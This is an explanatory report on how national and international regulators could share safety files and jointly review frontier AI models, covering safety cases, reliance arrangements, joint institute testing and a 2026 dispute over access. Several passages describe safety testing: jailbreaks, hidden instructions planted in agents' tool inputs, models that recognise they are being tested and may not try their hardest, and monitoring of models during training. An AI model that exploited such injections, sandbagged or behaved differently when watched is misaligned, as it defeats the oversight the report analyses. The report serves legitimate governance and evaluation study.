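# Shared Safety Files and Joint Review of Frontier AI by National and International Regulators

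## Why one AI system might face two reviews

In a joint review, two or more regulators examine the same product over the same period, often from the same documents, and then each makes its own decision. Medicines regulators do this because a company that wants to sell one drug in many countries would otherwise have to submit much the same evidence for a full review in each. Several researchers have proposed that governments approve the most powerful AI systems before developers train or release them, and that an international body oversee the process. If both ideas became law, a developer could face two full reviews of the same evidence for one system.

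### Training runs, safety cases and two keys

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what developers can build. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, count a model as frontier only if its capabilities could also endanger public safety. Developers create the model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips spend months adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) using a vast body of text, images and other data. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that only a few companies could carry out such runs in 2024, each once or twice a year. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the NPT is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

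Regulators cannot test a model before it exists, so several governments have used the amount of computation in its training run as a warning sign. They measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act puts models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in its "systemic risk" class, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, imposed reporting duties above 10²⁶. Proposals for international agreements mostly set lower thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggestions from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. These thresholds determine which models would face two reviews. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed the 10²⁴ threshold that Trager and colleagues suggest but fall below the European and American ones.

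*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares places such as the EU, Korea and Singapore, and finds that almost all address the same four functions in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else. Seventeen define which models their rules cover. Of these, only the EU and Korea set a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself, while the other fifteen use a written description or the kind of content the model produces. Much of one file could probably serve many of these reviewers, but a developer may have to submit a file in one country and not in another.

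The central document in such a file would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. The developer identifies the hazards, works out how they could cause harm, and evaluates the safeguards. Operators of nuclear power plants prepare similar cases. In the simplest kind of safety case for AI, the developer argues that the model is not capable of causing the harm. For example, the developer might claim that a model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks and cite its poor results on hacking tests as evidence. It would then have to explain why a model that fails those tests would also be of little help in a real attack. The dossier is the complete file, including the safety case and everything that supports it.

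Two competent reviewers could read the same dossier and disagree. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a test can shift a model's score significantly, and the UK AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Reviewers may also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, assumes that policymakers will need to show that a model is dangerous, whereas Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. A dossier with little evidence either way could therefore pass one review and fail the other.

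Dual-key approval requires both a national regulator and an international body to approve a training run or release. Supporters of international approval argue that national regulation leaves gaps. People anywhere can use a model over the internet, and a pathogen designed with its help could appear far from the country that licensed the model. Scholefield and colleagues add that competing states may neglect safety, and that checking compliance requires international cooperation because the supply chain for AI chips is global. Belfield worries that a state could become a "compute haven" by attracting developers with looser regulation.

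The argument for keeping a national review is largely practical. States have the power to enforce rules, and those with leading laboratories do not want foreign inspectors near the technology. Trager and colleagues leave contact with firms to domestic regulators partly for that reason and partly because domestic regulators can respond faster to violations.

### Three proposals for an international reviewer

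Under the national regulation Belfield proposes, a developer would first notify its government of a planned frontier run, later submit a structured case that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually wait for the regulator's approval, much as rocket operators do before a launch. Regulators could make a second decision before release, using independent tests. Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, which would sit above the national regimes and set standards, monitor compliance, and promote research and access to the benefits. Its tasks would not include approving individual systems, although its auditors might in time run tests inside data centres.

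Belfield writes that companies will not want to supply slightly different information in a dozen ways, or to carry out several training runs to satisfy several regimes. The proposed remedy is common standards and some specialisation among AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. However, Belfield is describing duplication between countries, not between a country and the international agency.

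The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend is closer to a dual key. A network of AI safety institutes would examine models above a compute threshold at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings, and could ask for a safety case. If a developer failed to convince the institutes that a model posed no unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that development paused.

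In their discussion of repeated testing, Scholefield and colleagues expect that the institutes will need to recognise one another's evaluation results. Their reason, which comes from Marta Ziosi and colleagues, is that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction.

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would avoid a second review by certifying states. It would check whether each country's own regulation met agreed minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold chips from them. The proposal is based on the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. A developer would normally deal only with its national regulator. The drawback is that nobody outside the home country would have to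 examine the AI system itself, unless the state chose to have the organisation monitor firms directly.

None of the three is a full dual-key scheme, but combining Belfield's national pre-approval with the kind of international judgement that Scholefield and colleagues want would create one.

No international body appears to have the power to approve or refuse AI systems in 2026. Scholefield and colleagues list the main initiatives up to early 2025, including the OECD's AI Principles, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe's framework convention, the first binding international treaty on AI. None of these licenses individual systems, and many rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, though the list would not include a body founded later. The EU comes closest, since its AI Act keeps non-compliant systems out of the internal market, but it acts as the regulator of its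 own territory, so for a developer it would be one more national reviewer. AI safety institutes already test models, but most have no power to refuse them.

### What two reviewers can share

Reviewers of the same AI system can share the developer's safety file, a written analysis of that file, or the decision to approve or refuse the system. The analysis records which tests the reviewer trusts, where the developer's argument is weak, and what the reviewer asked the developer to explain. If they share only the file, the developer writes it once, but each reviewer still has to read all of it. Sharing the analysis also saves the reviewers work, but makes one depend on the other's competence. If they share the decision, the second reviewer has nothing left to do.

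The World Health Organization (WHO) published *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) after its member states asked for practical guidance on using one another's work. The document's glossary defines work-sharing, reliance and recognition, but not information-sharing or concurrent review, so the meanings of those two terms below follow ordinary regulatory usage.

**Information-sharing** means exchanging reports, data or good practice without obliging the recipient to use them. If a report contains trade secrets, regulators may need the manufacturer's consent and a confidentiality agreement to share it.

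**Concurrent review** means that several regulators review the same application over the same period and each makes its own decision. WHO's closest term is joint assessment, in which the regulators also share their scientific assessments during the review. Concurrent review in the strict sense requires only a shared file and schedule.

In **work-sharing**, regulators divide an assessment between them. One medicines regulator may assess manufacturing quality while another assesses the clinical trials. They can send the company a single list of questions, and each uses the combined assessments to reach its own decision. Two AI reviewers might divide cyber and biological tests between them in the same way.

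WHO defines **reliance** as a regulator giving "significant weight" to another's assessment when making its own decision, for which it remains responsible and accountable. The regulator whose assessment others use is the reference reviewer.

**Recognition** means that one regulator accepts the other's decision without further assessment. It usually requires binding legal provisions, and mutual recognition usually requires proof that the two regulatory systems are equivalent. The EU introduced a procedure of this kind for medicines in 1995.

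Official usage is looser than this list. WHO counts work-sharing as a form of mutual reliance and recognition as a more formal kind of reliance. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) also names both as reliance mechanisms. WHO's vaccine-safety manual, *Covid-19 vaccines*, sets out a scale from fully independent decisions to mutual recognition. The table also covers what the reviewers share with each other.

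| Arrangement | File | Analysis | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing | Parts of it, if law and the developer allow | Sometimes, as finished reports | Separate |
| Concurrent review | Common | Separate, unless reviewers compare notes | Separate |
| Work-sharing | Common | Divided, then pooled | Separate |
| Reliance | Largely common | One reviewer's work carries weight with the other | Separate |
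| Recognition | The second reviewer needs little of it | One analysis serves both | Common |

Full recognition would defeat a dual-key rule, because the second regulator would approve whatever the first approved. Scholefield and colleagues use "recognition" in a weaker sense. They mean that the institutes would accept one another's test results, which WHO would call reliance. The scheme of Trager and colleagues is closer to full recognition, because certifying a country's regulator in advance is a way to establish that others should accept its decisions.

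Reliance and recognition also require both reviewers to assess the same product. WHO wants regulators to verify this every time, and makes the manufacturer responsible for confirming it and reporting anything new since the first application. An AI developer can alter a model far more easily than a drug company can reformulate a pill. Further training can remove a model's safety filters, so a version adjusted between two submissions may no longer match the first reviewer's report.

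### The case for joint review and the case against

Supporters first argue that separate reviews waste effort, because a company must answer similar questions twice and two sets of scarce specialists must examine the same results. WHO notes that in a joint assessment the company receives one set of questions, while the regulators share the work and learn from one another. Some regulators rely on others because they lack the expertise, and some because they have too little of it. The same shortage exists in AI. Trager and colleagues expect smaller states to gain from pooled monitoring, and Scholefield and colleagues relay a recommendation that regional institutes serve states without their own. WHO argues that reliance can lead to better decisions, because regulators have more evidence and can assign their own staff to work that nobody else can do. It rejects the charge that reliance weakens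 oversight or outsources responsibility.

WHO advocates this approach and expects it to shorten timelines, but asks regulators to measure the savings themselves. It also acknowledges that the costs come first, for changing legislation, introducing new procedures, training staff, and running trial reviews in parallel to build confidence. Medicines regulators can spread those costs over many applications. If only a handful of frontier training runs need approval each year, each one carries a much larger share.

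The argument against joint review is that a second review is meant to catch what the first missed, and sharing work makes that less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that each reviewer misses a dangerous flaw one time in ten. If they work independently, both miss it one time in a hundred. If the second adopts the first's analysis, both miss it one time in ten, and the public sees two approvals after a single examination. In general, the chance that a flaw gets through is p × q, where p is the chance that the first reviewer misses it and q is the chance that the second misses it once the first has. Sharing a safety file raises q somewhat, because both reviewers read the same imperfect tests. Sharing the analysis raises it further, and under full recognition, where the second regulator accepts the first's decision, q equals 1.

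Requiring two independent approvals also makes it more likely that a safe system will be blocked. If each reviewer wrongly refuses a safe system 10% of the time, the two together will block it 19% of the time.

Mistakes can also pass from one regulator to the next. WHO recommends relying on the original assessment, but accepts that in some cases a regulator may rely on a decision that was itself based on another regulator's. A third regulator that does this takes on any error the first one made, while being two steps removed from the evidence.

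Political pressure could spread the same way. Trager and colleagues want a governing board that guards against states using the international organisation for political ends outside its mandate, and they warn that states may try to use a monitoring body to gain access to frontier laboratories' technology. National reviewers can also come under pressure. In companion guidance on good regulatory practice, WHO observes that governments can influence a regulator by cutting its funds, and that this is easier when funding is annual. A second reviewer who relies on that regulator's report cannot easily tell whether such pressure influenced it.

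How much the two reviewers could share depends heavily on which states back them. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, partly because of fears of espionage, while Scholefield and colleagues hold that a treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective. Allies could agree fairly easily to rely on one another, but their reviewers would probably bring similar interests and assumptions, so a second review would add less. A second review would add the most between rivals, but neither side is likely to accept the other's analysis, so they may share little more than the safety file.

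## What AI safety institutes already share, and who controls access

The British and American AI safety institutes began testing unreleased models together in 2024. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, NIST. Under an earlier name, CAISI signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It later renegotiated both and extended the programme to three more companies, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements allow tests before and after a model's release.

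In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they did the same for OpenAI's o1. They tested both models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development before public release. This was concurrent review with shared findings, but neither institute had a decision to make. They gave their results to the developer, which chose how to respond. Each institute also relied largely on its own tests. A developer learns more from such a joint report than from one institute alone, but nobody can tell from it whether two teams measuring the same thing would get the same result.

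### Three exercises in testing the same thing

An international network of institutes has been working on that problem. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

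Members have run three joint testing exercises, mainly to learn which testing choices change a model's score. The third tested agents, which are models that plan a series of steps and carry them out with software tools (UK AISI, *International joint testing exercise*).

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers, use of several languages | Led by the UK, the US and Singapore |
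| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia each reran one language |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two agents, names withheld | About 1,500 tasks in nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| July 2025, cyber | Two open-source models, names withheld | Hacking challenges from two public collections | The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office |

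The United States does not appear among the listed participants in either 2025 exercise, although most of the leading developers are American.

The February 2025 exercise tested whether safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests, work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. (An LLM, or large language model, is an AI system that produces text.) The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, along with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts through the two models. Staff at the other institutes graded the replies in languages they knew, and a third LLM graded the same replies. The human graders accepted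 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and they failed most often against jailbreaks.

The LLM grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of Japanese replies, 15.0% of Telugu and 10.6% of Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. They usually disagreed over replies that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model listed the practical requirements and suggested consulting a lawyer. The LLM grader accepted the reply because of the warning, while the human grader rejected it because of the detail.

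Some of that spread probably comes from how the institutes graded. Each institute graded different languages, most used few people and did little cross-checking, and graders sometimes changed their minds when they reread a reply. The Japanese figure could therefore reflect a strict team as well as a weak LLM grader.

Differences in national law affected the grading too. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese replies by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether the models would breach copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A grader in a country with a longer copyright term could fail a reply that the Canadians had to pass. An international body and a national regulator could likewise disagree over a shared file without either being wrong.

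In the July 2025 fraud and data-leak tests, testers gave agents simulated tools, such as email or a file reader. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, the request was innocent, but the agent would find a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger, or a password among the tweets it had to post. Agents did much worse than chatbots. UK AISI puts the best pass rate in any language at about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Even the best combinations of model and risk reached only 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the February exercise. The two LLM graders disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's grading of the English replies, much as a second reviewer would check a first reviewer's report.

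The cyber tests came closest to having several reviewers repeat the same experiment. The three teams first used the same settings to make sure their set-ups matched. They allowed ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.7. They then varied the settings.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found that most of the changes made little difference to how often the models succeeded. The choice of test mattered far more. With standard instructions, the stronger model, "Model E", solved 67.5% of the challenges in one collection, Intercode, and only 10.5% in the other, Cybench. Doubling the token limit had almost no effect. When testers took away one of the agents' tools, the agents usually found a way to work without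 it, but used far more tokens. Without its Python tool, the other model, "Model F", used about 120 times as many tokens on Intercode.

Chance also played a large part. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did so on 39. If a model solves a task with probability s, two reviewers who each try it once will get different results with probability 2s(1 − s), which is 50% when s is 0.5 and 18% when s is 0.9. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so two reviewers who each made at least five attempts would remove much of this disagreement.

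The remaining differences could still decide whether a safety case is accepted. Rewording the instructions cut Model E's Intercode score from 67.5% to about 62%. If a safety case depended on the model scoring below 65%, a reviewer using the original wording would reject the claim, while one using the new wording would accept it. The agents also ran into bugs in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

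Small discrepancies between write-ups can also spread errors. Seah and colleagues report that results fell at higher temperatures for Model E, but AISI's summary lists Model F instead. A second reviewer who relied on the wrong document would draw the wrong conclusion about both models.

### What the July 2026 guidance covers

The network's members turned these lessons into their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not develop. It recommends that evaluators decide before testing exactly what they want to measure and why, check that their questions measure it, and score every model's answers by the same criteria. Prompts and settings may differ between models when the aim is to measure the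 most each model can do, since a prompt that works well for one may work poorly for another.

Evaluators can also inflate a score by adjusting their prompts until the model does well on the questions they will report. The network therefore wants them to split the questions into three sets: a handful for early experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% held back for the final run. They should check any LLM grader against human judgements on a sample of answers.

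The record-keeping rules would help a second reviewer most. Evaluators should keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and record the model version, test code, settings and whether the safeguards were on. They should also name the company that hosted the model, because hosts can run versions of the same model with different abilities. A second institute that got a different score could then check whether the set-up explained the difference before attributing it to the model. Evaluators should report any sign that a model detected that it was being tested, since it may behave differently in ordinary use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible.

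The document covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, most of the special problems of testing agents, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. A regulator would need all of these to decide whether to approve a model, so two reviewers could use the guidance to agree on how to run some of their tests, but not on what to conclude. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members say their next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

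The institutes have also not settled how much evaluators should disclose. Members agreed at a 2025 meeting in San Diego that others should be able to repeat an evaluation from its report, but not on how flexible report templates should be or what to keep secret, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive details such as test questions on biological weapons or hacking. Publishing these could help attackers, and it could spoil the test because developers might end up training models on the answers. Two government reviewers could exchange such questions in confidence, but only if both governments allowed it.

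### Who can demand a model

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. It relies on voluntary agreements, and only legislation would change that (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

American testing before release is also voluntary, but there is a formal process for giving the government access first. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told officials to design a testing framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", whom they help to choose.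 The order rules out compulsory licensing.

Press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before release. Under the order, the 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, who have early access, so the government may see a model well over 30 days before the public does. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The order leaves no room for another government to test alongside the American one. A foreign institute would presumably have to qualify as a trusted partner, and would then get access after the American government. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify.

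Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the US voluntary testing framework covers only hacking ability, and that a White House official said it was finished by its August deadline. The White House does not plan to publish the framework. According to Forlini (2026), only the companies that may choose to take part will know the details.

Mingyan Liu criticises this design in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes, and nobody has published the criteria for trusted partners. Liu wants government-funded research centres to assess the models independently, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. The secrecy would also hamper joint review, because AISI could not check its own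 results against a classified American test unless the US government shared it, and a developer could not put the test in a file for both reviewers.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the Act's threshold for systemic risk, but they do not need its approval before release. The Act is concerned with models on the European market, so if a developer supplied a model only to American customers, the Commission would probably have no better access to it than AISI.

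### The access dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026, a public dispute arose over which governments see new models first. Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Anthropic then launched Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and did not give it to AISI. In a letter published in September and reported by The Indian Express, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. Bloomberg reported that the company gave AISI no explanation.

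On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official said this had been its policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report and the reaction.

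The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had reversed its request, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the restoration of access.

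The evidence that AISI's access was fully restored is weaker than the headlines suggest. Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not name the other models, so his statement does not establish that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. It is also unclear how much access AISI had lost, since ministers never confirmed a loss beyond that model.

Even so, the episode shows that a government request can be enough to shut out a second reviewer. As far as is publicly known, the White House requested this but did not order it, and Anthropic appears to have complied. AISI had no legal power to insist on access. A company that depends on its home government for contracts and export permission will usually find it easier to refuse a foreign institute than its own government.

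A developer now loses very little by keeping a model from AISI, because it can release the model anyway. A dual-key rule would change that by requiring an international body to approve the release as well. Withholding the file from that body would then stop the developer's own launch, and a White House request for delay would hold up an American company. The rule would have to cover release inside the developer's home country. Otherwise a company could offer the model only to domestic customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, and avoid the second review.

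The American government has some reason to go first, because a model that is good at hacking could expose weaknesses in government systems, and officials may want time to repair them before more people can use it. This supports limiting who has the model during those weeks, but it is a weaker reason to exclude an allied government's testers if they can protect the model as well as the Americans can. Consecutive reviews also take longer. If the US government used its full 30 days and AISI then needed another 30, the developer would wait 60 days for both results, instead of 30 if the reviewers had started together. Project Orbis, a scheme for cancer drugs, reduces this kind of delay by having several regulators review an application over the same period.

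An institute that can lose its access at another government's request also has a reason not to embarrass that government or its companies, which could affect what it is willing to say as a second reviewer. None of the reports suggests that AISI softened a finding, but outsiders would struggle to tell if it had. A second reviewer under that pressure could be more likely to let through what the first missed, even if the two never shared any analysis.

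Narayan said he was confident that testing would continue, but that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on privileged access, help build a British industry of AI auditors, and study neglected problems such as how to trace the actions of AI agents. That might make AISI harder to ignore, but it would not give British testers access to Mythos 5.1 or its successor. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could respond by not selling it there.

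### Promises made since October

Governments and companies have announced three further arrangements, which so far are mostly agreements to do things later. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists regular exchanges on AI capabilities and testing methods, and information-sharing that can use the Five Eyes intelligence network for sensitive reports. Both governments also want technical standards that would let them recognise each other's security practices. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and have not yet committed to testing a model together. Each could pass on what it learned about an American model, but the partnership gives neither a right to see one.

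In November, six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. They promised to permit some independent testing, give early warning of dangers, and shut systems down when things go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. The call is relevant to the September dispute mainly because its signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies in the reported White House request. If the White House made such a request again, the two companies would have to choose between complying and keeping their public promise to allow some independent testing.

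In the White House accord, which Trump and leading AI companies signed at the end of September, the companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with external auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams that run those controls. Trump called the accord morally binding. Company representatives later met officials, and iDNES.cz (2026), a Czech news site, reported the resulting timetable on 4 December. The companies are to hire the auditors and form the internal teams by the end of 2026. They want the committee to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027, when it would begin to assess whether they are keeping to the accord.

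If those audits happen, they could produce evidence useful to government reviewers, provided the companies share it. They would not count as the second review that a dual-key rule requires, because the companies will hire the auditors themselves and the accord gives nobody the power to refuse a model.

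## What a shared safety file would contain

An audit or early access to a model gives one reviewer something to examine, but two reviewers who want to examine the same thing also need a common file. Medicines regulators have had one for more than twenty years.

### How drug companies file the same evidence in several countries

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States, the European Union or Japan arranges its application as a Common Technical Document (CTD), which has five modules. Regulators and drug companies from the three regions agreed on the format in 2000, through the body that is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), and many other countries have since adopted it. Before then, companies had to rearrange the same studies for each regulator.

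| Module | Contents | Same everywhere? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application forms, the proposed label, and anything else a region's law requires | No, each region sets its own rules |
| 2 | Overviews and summaries of the next three modules | Yes |
| 3 | Quality: how the company makes the drug, what it contains and how long it keeps | Mostly, with a section for regional information |
| 4 | Laboratory and animal studies | Yes |
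| 5 | Studies in people | Mostly, though some regulators want extra data or analyses |

The format specifies where each study goes, but not how much evidence is enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, expects patient-level trial data so that its statisticians can rerun the analysis, while the European Medicines Agency has traditionally worked mainly from the company's own analyses.

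*Advancing accelerated regulatory review with Real-Time Oncology Review* (Algorri, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) reports two panel discussions between FDA staff and drug companies that touched on differences between the files companies send to different regulators. Regulators interpret the ICH's guidelines on drug development and manufacturing differently. Companies that apply at different times may write a core dossier for the first region and then adapt it for the others. They can expect differences in packaging, names and specifications (the limits a batch must meet), and regulators sometimes disagree about a method, such as using near-infrared light to test a product. Companies don't have to send identical manufacturing files, but they have good reason to keep the differences few, because they must keep track of each one whenever they change the product later.

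### A document that company and regulator both write

The FDA's cancer centre uses the Assessment Aid, a single document with marked sections where the company summarises its data and the regulator's reviewers add their assessment. The template for the manufacturing version, the Product Quality Assessment Aid, is about 80 pages long, and the document is usually about 150 pages once the reviewers have finished. For a new drug application under Project Orbis, the company must complete its part within 30 days of applying. In the first section, the company lists the main differences between the files it is sending to different countries, so a reviewer abroad knows at the start where the American analysis may not apply. Reviewers from four specialisms then enter their findings, including risks and deficiencies.

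Algorri and colleagues also describe some drawbacks. Units within the FDA sometimes use their own templates, and the aid helps less when regulators review at different times. The FDA and the companies found the aid useful, but they either ran the scheme or gained from it.

A joint document for AI would have the same attraction, because reviewers could see at a glance who wrote what. It would also show them the developer's interpretation before they had formed their own. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, identified a similar hazard in AI companies. When an AI agent submits code with an explanation of what it did, the human reviewer tends to accept the stated intent, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026). The researchers analysed an imagined company, so their work identifies a plausible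 weakness but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Reviewers of a joint document could guard against the developer's influence by reading the raw test results before the developer's summary.

### How a safety case is built

In energy, petrochemicals and transport, regulators once judged safety mainly by whether a company had followed set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not encourage companies to assess their own systems thoroughly. Safety cases became an alternative. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace this history and adapt the method to AI. They assume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, and divide the case into four parts:

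- The **scope** describes the system and the conditions under which the case holds.
- The **objectives** set the level of safety that the system must reach.
- The **arguments** are claims which, if true, together show that the system meets the objectives.
- The **evidence** is the test results and other material that support the claims.

Critics in other industries say safety cases can create false confidence because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

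In this invented example, a developer wants to offer a model, M, to the public online while keeping the weights on its own servers. The main claim is that M does not give people with only basic scientific training meaningful extra help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a similar threshold for the middle of its three risk tiers, with extra help measured against the tools available in 2021.

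| Supporting claim | Evidence | What a reviewer might object to |
|---|---|---|
| Novices usually fail at a few known stages | Report by a panel of biologists | The panel may have missed an easier route |
| M does not get them past those stages | Trial with 80 novices, half of them using M | The trial is too small |
| This will stay true with better prompts and tools for a year | Tests by people skilled at getting the most out of models, and a forecast | The testers may not have tried hard enough |
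| M did its best in the tests | A search of its written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test | M may not write down everything that affects its behaviour |

In the trial, 6 of the 40 people with M completed a harmless practice task (15%), compared with 5 of the 40 without it (12.5%). One reviewer might accept the second claim because the gap is small. A stricter reviewer might ask for a larger trial, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −13 to +18 percentage points, which does not rule out M raising the success rate from 12.5% to about 30%. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take about 360 people in each group.

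The main claim also depends on all four supporting claims being true. If the developer is 95% sure of each, and the claims are independent, it can be only about 81% sure of all four (0.95⁴). It is therefore useful for developers to state their confidence in each claim as well as in the conclusion, as Buhl and colleagues recommend.

Tests alone cannot establish a very low level of risk. For illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. If 100 people a year tried to cause such an event with M's help, each attempt's chance of succeeding because of M would have to stay below one in a billion. Testers who see no successes in N trials can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/N, so they would need around three billion trials. The case therefore has to rest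 on an argument about what M cannot do, and most disagreement between two reviewers is likely to be about that argument.

### How OpenAI uses safety cases

Developers have begun to apply the method to training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

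OpenAI's guidelines cover three kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, confining it to a sealed computer environment, and monitoring what it does. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"), a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review process. Someone who did not write the safety case writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must reply. Senior research and safety leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the case, and the company should have a plan to pause the affected training if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

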